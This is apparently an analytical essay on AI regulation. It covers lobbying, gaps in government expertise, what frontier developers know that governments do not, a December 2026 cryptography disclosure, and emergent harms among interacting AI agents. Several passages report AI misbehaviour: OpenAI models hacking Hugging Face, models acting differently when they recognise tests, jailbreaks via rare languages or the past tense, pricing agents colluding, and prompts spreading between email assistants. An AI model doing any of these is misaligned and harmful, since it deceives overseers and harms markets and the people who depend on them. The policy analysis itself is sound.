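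Companies have other advantages that don't appear in lobbying reports. Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, cites Paul Nemitz, an adviser to the European Commission, on the "power asymmetry" between large technology firms and states. The firms move easily across borders, while enforcement falls to many small, poorly funded agencies, each with its own territory and function. Governments also buy the firms' systems for security and surveillance, which gives governments their own reasons to keep the details secret. Large firms also have personal access to political leaders. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly told Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea.

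Veitch goes further and argues that autonomous AI is moving beyond the law's reach, because the categories "legal" and "illegal" do not apply to what it does. The Commerce Department's action in June is a strong counterexample. The department did not need to decide whether a model can break the law, because it could give an order to the company that ran it. A determined government can win a confrontation like that. The asymmetry between companies and agencies probably matters more in the ordinary work of drafting and enforcing rules, where a company can keep specialists on the subject all year and an agency often cannot.

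### The evidence for ignorance

Officials lack expertise. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in April 2026 that agencies had trouble recruiting people able to evaluate AI contractors' proposals, and did not systematically share what they learned with one another (City Zero, *The Cost of Staying Ahead*, 2026). The report dealt with buying AI, but an agency that can't judge a contractor's proposal is unlikely to be better at judging a developer's safety case. The European Commission's AI safety unit has about 40 people, and the 60-member scientific panel that advises on frontier models was appointed only in June 2026, two years after the EU adopted the AI Act.

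Experts also give officials conflicting advice. Kornbluh reports that Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, warned in November of "a meaningful risk" of an AI takeover within six to twelve months. Narayanan and Kapoor, whose essay describes AI as a normal technology, expect its effects to spread over decades. A legislator without technical training has little basis for choosing between them. But Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to collect better evidence about AI, so the disagreement doesn't justify rejecting a bill that requires audits and incident reports.

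A shortage of experts can be a political choice. *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it*, a 2026 commentary in Federal News Network, argues that the government has depleted expertise it needs to rebuild. But expertise alone may not be enough. In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* (2026), the economist James Broughel warns that agencies equipped with AI might produce better-looking justifications instead of better decisions if their incentives stay the same.

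### Checking the predictions

If ignorance is the main cause of delay, better-informed people and institutions should act sooner. This seems true of individual legislators. Obernolte has a master's degree in artificial intelligence and Lieu has a degree in computer science, and both wrote bills early. Institutions don't fit the prediction well. The EU legislated before it had its scientific panel. State legislatures, which have smaller staffs than Congress, passed laws on frontier developers while Congress passed none.

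A defender of the ignorance explanation could reply that the first state laws mainly make developers publish and report things, and that legislators need to know very little to write such a law but much more to specify which tests a model must pass. The postponement of the AI Act's high-risk duties fits this reply, because the technical standards were late. The reply also fits events in California, where Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill in September 2024, asked a group of experts for advice, and signed a new law a year later. However, the second bill was also milder, which made it easier for the industry to accept, so the experts' advice may not fully explain why it became law.

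If politics is the main cause, governments with the same evidence should act differently. California, New York and Illinois did act differently from the federal government, though their legislators were dealing with the same companies and much the same published research. Democrats controlled the governorship and both chambers in all three states, while Republicans controlled Congress and the White House. This test is weaker than it looks, though, because two equally uncertain governments can still act differently if one is more afraid of a bad rule and the other of a disaster.

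The effects of ignorance and politics are easier to separate in a period when the evidence changed and the politics did not. The summer of 2026 comes close. The attack on Hugging Face gave Congress an incident to discuss, and members of both parties called it a warning. The leadership stayed the same, and no vote followed. Politics therefore looks like the larger obstacle to federal rules on testing and reporting. Missing knowledge explains more of the delay when a rule has to specify technical details, as the AI Act's high-risk rules do.

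### How uncertainty and weak rules sustain each other

Ignorance and politics are hard to separate as causes of slow regulation, partly because each makes the other worse, even if nobody plans it. Opponents of a rule can point out that nobody has shown how often AI agents cause serious harm. They are often right, partly because no federal law requires companies to report such harm. California and New York require the largest developers to report critical safety incidents, but only to state officials. The FRONTIER Act would have required reports to the federal government. Without it, when Congress takes up the subject again in 2027, it will know mostly what developers chose to publish, what leaked, and what a few states collected, and opponents can again argue that there is little evidence.

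Uncertainty about other countries has a similar effect. In September, European commissioners were asking whether tougher rules would do economic and geopolitical harm if nobody else followed, and they had reached no conclusion by the end of the month. Fear of losing a race is a political motive, but its strength depends on facts that few people know, such as how many weeks a testing requirement would delay a developer and how far behind its foreign rivals are. Companies are the best source for the length of the delay, and they have an interest in making it sound long.

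### The case for restraint

A government can also understand AI reasonably well and decide to wait. Rules are hard to remove once companies and officials organise their work around them. Legislators who write rules early are also likely to guess wrong, as the EU did when its first draft of the AI Act left out general-purpose models. A law that required the tests used in 2024 could have left developers paying for tests that every current model passes. The largest companies can most easily afford these costs, so a bad rule may protect them from smaller rivals.

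The harm from a bad rule is also harder to notice than that from a bad product. Someone injured by an AI system can complain, but a patient whose treatment came two years late because a rule slowed research will probably never know the rule caused the delay. Investment can also move abroad, and a country that loses its AI companies loses most of its power over them. French President Emmanuel Macron has warned that if the US and China keep all the leading companies, Europe may have the best regulations in the world and nothing to regulate. In the meantime, courts can apply existing law, and the June export controls showed that a government can halt a release without a new statute.

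This is a good argument against detailed rules written in haste, but a much weaker one against a duty to report incidents, which costs little and is easy to repeal. It also assumes that people can repair any harm done during the wait, which experts such as Christiano doubt. A government that waits on purpose should use the time to learn, and a $10 million testing centre and voluntary tests seem too small an effort for that.

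Restraint does not obviously justify blocking state laws either, since other governments could learn from them. Supporters of a single national rulebook answer that developers sell the same model everywhere, so the strictest state in effect regulates the whole country. That objection is fair when states impose conflicting technical requirements, but weaker when developers only have to send the same incident report to several states.

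### What the midterms changed

Democrats won control of Congress in the November 2026 elections, starting in January 2027. They plan bills on independent testing of advanced models, companies' liability and electricity costs from data centres, according to a Reuters story in AsiaOne, *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). On 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline for a bipartisan AI safety bill. According to Kornbluh, government-assigned testers would check models before release, and states could still pass stricter laws. The June draft would have frozen many of those laws.

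Trump can veto any of these bills, and Congress needs two thirds of both chambers to override him. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the veto threat as a reason for Congress to write light rules that the president could sign. Democrats could instead attach AI provisions to the routine bills that Congress has to pass every year. In a Reuters poll in October, most voters wanted new AI regulation, but the clearest result in November was on data centres, which voters rejected in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Chuck Schumer, who is expected to lead the Senate, has named energy costs as a priority. Congress may address those costs before model testing because voters can see them on their electricity bills.

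Control of House committees could make a difference sooner than any new law. In October, Democratic committee leaders asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX to describe their security practices and report unintended behavior by their AI tools. As members of the minority, they could only ask. From January, Democrats will be able to compel testimony through subpoenas, which the president can't veto.

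## What AI developers know that governments do not

Frontier developers hold much that outsiders rarely see, including unreleased models, details of how staff use them, training methods, test results, data on customers' use and records of near misses. Members of a committee need to know what to ask for before they can use a subpoena well. Disclosure could reduce this gap in knowledge, but not the uncertainty that developers share with everyone else.

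### What stays inside the company

Bengio and colleagues note that leading AI companies have internal systems more capable than those the public can use. A developer may hold a model back because testing is unfinished, because rivals could learn from it or because it is dangerous. Axios reports in *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) that OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and that only trusted testers would initially get its most powerful cybersecurity abilities. An agency that examines only released products can't judge how soon a dangerous ability will reach the public, or how long the agency has to write a rule.

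Developers also use unreleased models for their own coding and research, which is called internal deployment. Product safety laws mostly apply when a company sells or releases something, and a model used only by staff has no customers who could report problems. Companies also have a competitive reason to say little, since rivals could guess their next steps from the research tasks the model handles. Without this information, a government can't tell whether an AI agent has access to the company's most sensitive servers, who checks its work, or how much it is speeding up the development of its successor.

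Developers keep training methods and data secret to protect their intellectual property, their lead over competitors and the security of their models. Bengio and colleagues accept these reasons as legitimate, but add that secrecy can hide the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material. Researchers have shown that filtering the training data can keep a model from acquiring dangerous knowledge, for instance about biological threats. Without access to the data, an agency can't tell whether a developer took this precaution. A university can't find out by training a comparable model either, because that costs hundreds of millions of dollars, a cost that has grown about 3.5-fold each year since 2020.

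Developers choose which test results to publish. Detailed results from a test of whether a model can help build a weapon might help someone build one. A bad result can also put off customers or become evidence in a lawsuit. Axios reported that in September, OpenAI and Anthropic were trying to persuade investors that their businesses were growing fast while assuring governments that their models did not pose unacceptable risks. A regulator who sees only a summary can't judge how hard the company tried to make the model fail, or whether it set itself a sensible danger threshold. According to Bengio and colleagues, there is no established mechanism for checking a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable before it releases a model.

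Usage data contains customers' private details and business secrets, so developers have legal and commercial reasons to keep it confidential. But a financial regulator might need such records to learn that forty banks run their refund agents on the same model, or how often customers persuade those agents to pay out. The developer also has incomplete information, because it handles the agent's requests while the bank knows what happened to the customer's money. Bengio and colleagues warn that when one model serves many industries, even its developer has trouble tracking all its uses.

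A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. It leaves no victim to complain, and a written record of it could later show in court that the company knew of a danger. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI acknowledged that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the attack. Hugging Face could notice that attack, but if a firewall stops an agent's similar attempt, the developer may be the only one who knows. A regulator who counts only successful attacks will underestimate how often agents try.

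### How much companies publish

The best-known measure of company transparency is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers out of 100 on how much they publish about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports an average score of 40.69, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. Part of the fall may be due to changes in the index, since the 2025 edition had new questions and included some companies for the first time.

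Companies that sell mainly to other businesses, such as IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, were consistently more transparent than those that sell to consumers. One likely reason is that a large business customer can refuse to buy until it gets answers. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. The researchers suggest that these five have an incentive to avoid a low score but little to gain from a high one.

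The scores also depend on effort, since companies that prepared their own transparency reports and worked with the researchers did considerably better. The index covers only public information, so a developer could score badly and still show a great deal to a government in private. But most legislators and agencies have to rely on what companies publish, and on average companies earned less than half the available points.

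### What developers don't know either

The gaps in developers' own understanding start with training. Developers can't directly train a model to be helpful and truthful, so they train it on something measurable, such as predicting the next word of a text, then train it further to be useful and safe. Bengio and colleagues explain that the measurable goal only partly matches the intended one, and that the safety training may not carry over to every kind of request. Researchers have got past safeguards by writing in a language rare in the training data, or by putting a harmful request in the past tense. Developers also can't always predict what behaviour will emerge in a new model.

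Looking inside a model is of limited help because the model contains billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, and a single piece of knowledge may involve many of them. Researchers' methods for interpreting a model's inner workings rest on major simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them incorrectly.

Developers therefore depend heavily on tests, which are an unreliable guide to how a model will behave in use. Bengio and colleagues call this problem the evaluation gap. In one study they cite, language models trained to sound warm or empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models. In another study, of more than 300,000 real medical interactions, models with strong test scores still gave some unsafe or ambiguous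 answers. Models also increasingly recognise tests and may behave differently in them, which makes test results weaker evidence.

A regulator would learn from disclosure whether the developer of the bank's refund agent had tested it against dishonest customers, how many of them succeeded, and whether the developer released it anyway. Nobody yet knows how many will succeed next year, after customers have learned new tricks and the developer has replaced the model, so demanding more documents from the developer won't help with that question. A regulator could learn more from a small trial or from monitoring the agent in use.

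Sometimes a developer has data that would reveal a harm but has never checked it for one. Bengio and colleagues point out that companies have weak incentives to reduce harms that fall on other people, and presumably their incentives to search for those harms are weak too. If outside researchers could study the data, they might discover something that neither the company nor the government knew. A duty to report findings could make such discoveries less likely if a company decides it is safer not to study a problem than to have to report it.

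### The cryptography weaknesses of December 2026

Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps payments, passwords and messages private. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The researchers made the discoveries "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. As far as the public record shows, staff at the two companies were the first to know. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the security expert Christopher Soghoian (2026) raises the possibility that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking agency, already knew, and points out that only people with access to classified information can say.

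Anthropic and OpenAI say they promptly told the US government. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) then learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. The chief executive of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, said the company had also received a briefing. The public found out on 2 December, when the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) jointly announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". Their statement named neither the companies nor the algorithms.

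The NSA may have known for some time before that. *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, cites anonymous sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. One source said Anthropic's pause began in October. According to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026), the agency disputes reports that it asked for a pause. If the sources are right, the NSA was worried at least a month before it warned the public.

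Anthropic and OpenAI also named no algorithms, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. There is a good security reason for withholding the methods. Replacing cryptography takes years, and the NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). Anthropic's earlier conduct fits this explanation. In July it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which described attacks on HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and on a reduced version of the widely used AES cipher, neither of which affected any system in use. In November it showed outside cryptographers and the US government a theoretical attack on newer standards before publishing it. Withholding the dates is harder to justify, because they would probably be of little use to an attacker and outsiders need them to check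 that the companies reported promptly.

Suppose a financial regulator in a country without access to the classified channels wants to know whether its banks are safe. Its mathematicians can check Anthropic's November papers, but those concern a different problem. In mid-2027 it can test whether Anthropic's and OpenAI's public websites have switched, as promised, to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. It can't find out which algorithms are weak or how much an attack would cost. It also can't easily judge whether the companies' new safeguards will stop customers from finding the same weaknesses with commercial models.

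Official reassurances are of limited help to this regulator. The three US agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat", but they made that assessment "in consultation with these technology companies", and outsiders can't tell how much of it is independent. The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid but would not identify the algorithms.

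The regulator could also watch what better-informed organisations do, but those organisations have responded differently. Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward the migration of their own systems by several years, to the first half of 2027, while the NCSC kept its deadline of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems. Experts were guessing at what had been discovered. Soghoian describes one who inferred from the NSA's guidance that it might be an attack on widely used 256-bit elliptic curves, and another who heard from a source that one such curve was "broken". A regulator who acted on these rumours might push banks into a rushed upgrade, which Soghoian warns would cost far more than a planned one and could take important systems down.

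The US government's public communications also reflected uneven knowledge. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the country's civilian cryptography standards, announced on 3 December that it had assessed the results reported by Anthropic and remained confident in its post-quantum standards (NIST, 2026). Soghoian thinks the announcement referred to the November papers, and notes that it did not seem to address the private discoveries. According to Reuters, the NSA is considering requiring companies to show it significant findings first. That would narrow the knowledge gap between AI developers and one intelligence agency, but might leave the agencies that oversee banks and hospitals no better informed.

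Whether the attack works would be easy to settle compared with most questions about how an AI model will behave. A mathematician who had the method could check the proof or, in some cases, run the attack on a weakened version of the algorithm. The companies could inform the financial regulator in confidence, at much less risk than publishing the method.

### Comparison with drugs, aircraft and banks

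The fact that AI developers know more than governments is not necessarily alarming in itself. Drug makers, aircraft manufacturers and banks also know more than their regulators, yet people mostly fly and take medicine safely. But regulators in those industries have better access to data than governments have for AI, and drugs and aircraft change much less than AI systems do.

| Industry | What the regulator can see | How stable the product is |
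|---|---|---|
| Drugs | Trial data before sale, reports of side effects afterwards | Fixed formula; major changes need approval |
| Aviation | Design documents, test results, incident reports, flight recorders | Fixed design; major changes need approval |
| Banking | Regular accounts in a standard form, inspections on site | Investments can change daily |
| Frontier AI | Mostly what developers publish or volunteer, plus what a few recent laws require | Developers can update or replace a model within months |

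A drug company has to give the US Food and Drug Administration its trial data before it can sell a new drug, and the agency's statisticians can reanalyse the data. Drugs still have an evaluation gap. Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx for five years before withdrawing it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. But all the evidence from those five years concerned the same molecule, whereas evidence about an AI model may lose much of its value as soon as the developer replaces the model.

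Aviation regulators have also missed things that a manufacturer knew. Late in the design of the 737 MAX, Boeing made a piece of its flight-control software more powerful, and key officials at the Federal Aviation Administration did not fully understand the change. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft within days of the second, because they knew which planes shared the design and which airlines flew them. Aircraft engineers can also state how reliable a system has to be, and they aim for less than about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Bengio and colleagues note that computer scientists can't yet offer robust, quantified assurances that an AI system will avoid specific harmful behaviours.

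Banking is the closest match, because a bank can change its investments overnight. Supervisors therefore collect accounts regularly and send in examiners, some of whom work with a single large bank all year. A government could give AI regulators similar access to frontier developers, though the examiners would still face questions that the developers themselves can't answer. Access also doesn't guarantee action. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had identified some of the bank's problems but had not done enough to make it fix them quickly.

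## Why many interacting AI systems are harder to understand than one

An examiner with full access to a developer can test its model, read its records and still miss emergent harm, which arises when systems interact even though none is harmful or defective alone. For example, forty banks might use AI agents to handle disputed charges, while shops use their own agents to contest refunds. Every agent might pass its tests. But if the shops' agents learn that the banks' agents tend to drop any case that runs past ten messages, they may start sending extra messages, and customers with good claims will lose.

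Testing AI agents separately covers none of the pairs they can form, and *n* agents can form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Ten agents make 45 pairs, which a regulator could test one by one, but a thousand agents make 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million groups of three. These figures can exaggerate the difficulty, because most agents never interact with one another, and traders on an exchange affect one another mainly through the price, which anyone can watch.

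### How interaction defeats inspection

In a feedback loop, an agent's output becomes part of its own later input. A trading agent sells shares, which lowers the price. Other agents treat the lower price as bad news and sell too, which lowers the price the first agent sees even further. A test at a fixed price can't reveal this, because the agent's sales don't move the price. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) describes a similar problem in auctions whose rules make it best for each bidder to bid what the item is really worth to them. When automated bidders keep adjusting to one another, their bids may never settle at those values.

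Agents that take information from one another also copy errors. Hammond and colleagues had a language model repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, and tested after each rewrite whether a model could still answer factual questions about the original. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. Someone who checked a single rewrite would have found a loss of only about five percentage points. Harmful instructions can spread the same way. In a simulation of up to a million agents, one doctored image compromised the whole network through routine conversations, and the number of steps needed grew only logarithmically with the number of agents.

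Agents with different names may run on the same underlying model and fail on the same input at the same time. If the errors of any two forecasters have correlation ρ, the average of *n* forecasts is as accurate as the average of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, cite research in which ten AI forecasters were as accurate as about 1.4 independent ones, which by this formula implies a correlation of about 0.68. At that correlation, a thousand forecasters would be only as accurate as about 1.5 independent ones. A regulator who treats forty banks' agents as forty separate judgments could badly overestimate how much protection their number provides.

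Agents and their owners also adapt to rules, which can weaken the rules without making them useless. Hammond and colleagues cite an experiment on spoofing, the practice of placing fake orders to mislead other traders. As researchers improved the detector, the spoofing strategy changed to evade it, but the fake orders became less effective.

### A classification of multi-agent risks

Hammond and colleagues sort failures by the agents' goals and whether people want them to cooperate. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to work together, as when two self-driving cars swerve to the same side to avoid each other. Conflict occurs when agents with different goals fail to cooperate, for instance because they can't reach a deal that would have suited both. Collusion occurs when agents cooperate where people want them to compete, as in markets. Seven risk factors can lead to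 these failures.

| Risk factor | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Agents hide or misstate what they know | A trading agent learned to manipulate a financial benchmark to raise its profit |
| Network effects | A small change alters the behaviour of a whole network | A developer's update accidentally disconnects a vast number of agents |
| Selection pressures | Training or competition favours harmful traits | In a repeated cooperation game, GPT-4 agents cooperated less over successive generations |
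| Destabilising dynamics | Agents reacting to one another cause runaway changes | The Flash Crash of 2010 |
| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make believable promises, or make threats that nobody can call off | A Soviet system for launching nuclear weapons if the leadership was incapacitated |
| Emergent agency | A group gains abilities or goals that no member has | Someone divides a harmful task among models that would each refuse the whole |
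| Multi-agent security | Connections between agents give attackers new openings | A malicious prompt copies itself from one email assistant to the next |

The report acknowledges that the factors overlap, and it doesn't estimate how likely each one is to cause harm. It is more useful as a list of things to test for, since developers mostly test their systems in isolation. In early 2025, the report described groups of advanced agents doing important work as still relatively rare. By September 2026, according to Wang and Saxena, the brokerage Robinhood alone reported more than 150,000 trading accounts run by agents.

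### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

The best-documented case of emergent harm among automated systems is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, then recovered most of it within the hour.

Traders were already nervous about Greek debt when a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency trading firms, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and then began passing them rapidly among themselves. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster, although few other buyers were left. Each program was following its instructions, and a test of the selling program in a calm market would probably have gone well.

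Staff at the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), took 147 days to explain a crash that lasted minutes on 6 May 2010, even though the regulators could demand detailed trading records from the exchanges and firms involved. According to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, the staff released preliminary findings on 18 May and full findings on 30 September.

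Even then the explanation was incomplete. An analyst quoted in WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* concluded from the findings that "there was no market manipulation". In 2015 US prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with spoofing the futures market that day, and he later pleaded guilty. Experts still disagree about how much his fake orders contributed to the crash. According to a 2017 study, high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse.

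Stopping the crash required much less knowledge than explaining it. An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange paused trading for five seconds, and prices there soon began to recover. In June, more than three months before the full findings came out, the SEC and the brokerage industry's own regulator set up a trial of circuit breakers for individual shares, as WatersTechnology reported.

### Pricing algorithms

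Collusion among algorithms is harder to notice than a crash, because prices may rise slowly and stay high. In 2020 Calvano and colleagues had simple learning algorithms set prices in a simulated market. The algorithms first tried prices at random, then gradually learned which ones earned the most, given what everyone had charged in the previous round. They couldn't communicate, and nobody had programmed them to collude. After hundreds of thousands of rounds, they typically earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit that full collusion would have brought. If one algorithm cut its price, the others cut theirs for a while and then returned to the high price, which made undercutting unprofitable.

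Assad and colleagues looked for the same effect at German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stations did not have to report which software they used, so the researchers inferred adoption from sudden changes in how often and how quickly each station changed its prices. In the 2020 version of the study, adoption raised profit margins by about 9% on average, but only at stations with local competitors. Where two stations competed, margins did not change if only one adopted the software, but rose by 28% if both did. The increase took about a year to appear.

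This is a nearly pure case of emergent harm, because the software had no measurable effect on margins until a competitor also used it. It is also real-world evidence, unlike most research on the subject. Its main weakness is that the researchers had to guess who had adopted the software and couldn't observe how it worked.

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes that the older algorithms often needed long training and that competitors might be able to exploit them. A language model can start setting prices as soon as it is given written instructions. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found that such models quickly reached prices above the competitive level in simulated markets, and that harmless-looking changes to the instructions affected how high the prices went. A regulator who read those instructions might find no mention of collusion.

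It is less clear whether this would happen in ordinary commerce. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that most experiments use identical or nearly identical agents in very simple markets, whereas real companies use different models, instructions and data. These differences may make it harder for agents to settle on a common high price. But the simple experiments become more relevant if most companies in a market buy the same pricing agent.

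### Language models in simulated markets

Wang and Saxena tested whether a group of trading agents could cause a crash. They first tested single decisions by giving three language models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google, 108 market descriptions three times each. In every description, the model owned 300 shares and had to buy, sell or hold. Half of the descriptions included an unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company for accounting irregularities. The DeepSeek and Google models sold every time they saw this report, and the OpenAI model sold 77% of the time. Nearly every sale was of all 300 shares.

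The researchers then simulated a market in which up to 800 agents made decisions at the rates they had measured. Each agent decided once every four minutes, and other traders bought whenever the price fell below the share's true value of $100. Without agents, the fake report lowered the price by 0.1%. With 200 agents following the DeepSeek model's pattern, it caused a fall of at least 5% in 92% of runs, and with 300 agents, in every run. The other traders could have absorbed the same number of shares over ten minutes, but the agents' orders all arrived within four.

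Agents could also worsen a crash that started elsewhere. A simulated shock the size of the 2010 crash lowered the price by 9.2% without agents and by 17.3% with 400 DeepSeek agents, which tended to sell after large falls. Agents using the OpenAI model did not react to price changes and made no difference to the size of the fall. Mixing the three models did not prevent the crash after the fake report, because agents using any of them usually sold in response to it.

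The wrong test could easily have reassured a regulator. In 2013 hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to post a false report of explosions at the White House. The Google model sold only 28% of the time when shown the original tweet, and when it didn't sell, it usually mentioned the hack or called the report a hoax. When the researchers replaced "Barack Obama" with "the President", it sold 96% of the time. The model apparently recognised a famous hoax without being any more careful about new ones.

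These results come from a simplified market, and in most of the tests the price moved as easily as that of a thinly traded share. In a market five times deeper, 1,500 agents were enough to cause a crash in every run. That is about 1% of Robinhood's agent-run accounts, but they would all have to trade the same share using the same model. When each agent worked to its own schedule, waiting one to ten minutes between decisions, 400 agents caused a crash in only 13% of runs, although 600 still did so in 97%.

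Other experiments have had mixed results. In *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), language models traded with one another for 20 rounds, and prices rose above the asset's true value before falling back, whether the traders all used the same model or used several. But *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey, describes Federal Reserve experiments in which language models followed the crowd less than human participants did, relying mostly on their own information. The survey also cites a study in which models copied analysts' ratings when their instructions included them. These findings may be compatible, since agents that ignore one another will still act alike if they run on similar models and read the same news. The survey found no study that measured herding among AI agents in live markets.

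Tests of single agents can be informative about group behaviour if someone combines them with a good model of how the agents affect one another. Wang and Saxena used separate decisions by single models to predict how often the market would crash, then checked the prediction by having the OpenAI model make live decisions for all 200 agents after the headline. The market crashed in nine of ten runs, exactly as predicted. This suggests that *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) goes too far in claiming that tests of single agents can't predict collusion or cascading failures at all. However, economists have good models of how agents interact in a stock market but mostly lack them for agents negotiating refunds or sharing out hospital beds.

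### Ashby's law of requisite variety

In the 1950s the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby proposed a mathematical limit on what any regulator can do, whether it is a thermostat, an animal's nervous system or a government agency. Ashby described regulation as a game using a table in which each row is a disturbance, each column is a possible response, and each cell is the resulting outcome. The regulator sees the disturbance and then chooses a response. The basic version of this limit requires that no outcome appear twice in the same column, so the same response to two different disturbances always produces different outcomes.

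With 1,024 possible disturbances and 16 possible responses, the table has 1,024 rows and 16 columns. Each outcome can appear at most once in each column, so the regulator can produce it for at most 16 disturbances. Across all 1,024 disturbances, there must therefore be at least 1,024/16 = 64 different outcomes, however well the regulator chooses. To keep the outcome constant, the regulator would need 1,024 responses.

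In logarithms to base 2, the disturbances have a variety of 10 bits and the responses 4 bits, which leaves at least 6 bits, or 64 outcomes. If some disturbances are more likely than others, entropy (*H*), a measure of uncertainty, replaces the simple count:

*H*(*E*) ≥ *H*(*D*) + *H*(*R*|*D*) − *H*(*R*)

Here *D* is the disturbance, *R* the response and *E* the outcome. The condition is now that, for a given response, the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance. The term *H*(*R*|*D*) measures how much the response varies when the disturbance stays the same. It is zero if the regulator always responds to the same disturbance in the same way, and the outcome's minimum uncertainty is then *H*(*D*) − *H*(*R*). If the regulator can't tell the disturbances apart and picks responses unrelated to them, *H*(*R*|*D*) equals *H*(*R*), and the responses don't reduce the minimum. In this calculation,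 even 16 well-designed powers don't lower the minimum for an agency that doesn't know which problem it is facing.

Interacting AI agents can produce far more kinds of disturbance than an agency has kinds of response, but the law implies that regulators are bound to lose only if the condition about columns holds, and in practice it often doesn't. Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, called the law "a limited tautology" and warned that treating it as a general truth could lead designers to overlook effective controls. The law also counts how many different outcomes are possible, not how many are bad, so all 64 outcomes might be acceptable, or one of them might be a disaster.

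### How blunt tools make the problem smaller

Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives a version that allows for buffering, meaning anything that absorbs disturbances without a special response to each. If *V* is variety in bits and *K* is the reduction due to buffering, then:

*V*(*E*) ≥ *V*(*D*) − *V*(*R*) − *K*

Suppose a buffer lets each response produce the same outcome for 64 different disturbances. Then *K* is 6 bits, and the minimum number of outcomes in the worked example falls from 64 to one. Principia Cybernetica Web gives the example of a bacterium that finds food and avoids poison with only two actions, increasing or decreasing its random movement.

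Bank capital is a buffer of this kind. A bank with enough of it can survive a loss from bad loans, fraud or an AI agent that pays out too many refunds, and the supervisor doesn't have to predict which will happen. A circuit breaker responds to a disruption whatever its cause, but only after the disruption has started. Limits on speed give people time to react and can stop agents from all acting at once.

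Wang and Saxena tested several such tools on the simulated agents. One automatically froze the agents' new orders for ten minutes after a sudden fall in price. Another capped each agent's holding and stopped it from trading once it had lost 3%. With both in place, 400 agents no longer caused or deepened a crash. Both tools use prices and holdings, which the broker already has, so they work without any information about why an agent wants to sell.

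But a blunt tool can also fail or do harm. US exchanges pause trading in a large company's stock if its price stays at a limit 5% above or below its recent average for 15 seconds. In 300 runs with the fake report, this pause never started, because the agents' orders were spread over four minutes and the average fell along with the price. A common safety measure for a single investor is a stop-loss order, which automatically sells a holding when its price drops to a set level. In the simulation, these orders turned 400 of 450 shocks into price drops of more than half, because each round of sales triggered the next.

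The automatic freeze also caused false alarms. In an hour without any shock, it stopped the DeepSeek agents an average of 0.6 times and the Google agents 2.4 times. A regulator can reduce false alarms by setting a higher threshold. Blunt tools like the freeze require less knowledge of how the agents trade, but a regulator still needs some to choose a sensible threshold.

### Whether risk-based regulation can handle emergent harm

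Risk-based regulation, such as the EU's AI Act, sets stricter duties for uses of AI that might do more harm. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that this approach is "structurally incapable" of managing emergent harm. It assumes that officials can list the risks in advance, that the link between cause and effect is stable, and that companies do not change their behaviour much in response to the rules. Paz argues that all three assumptions fail for AI, and that better risk assessments won't help because the fault lies in the approach itself.

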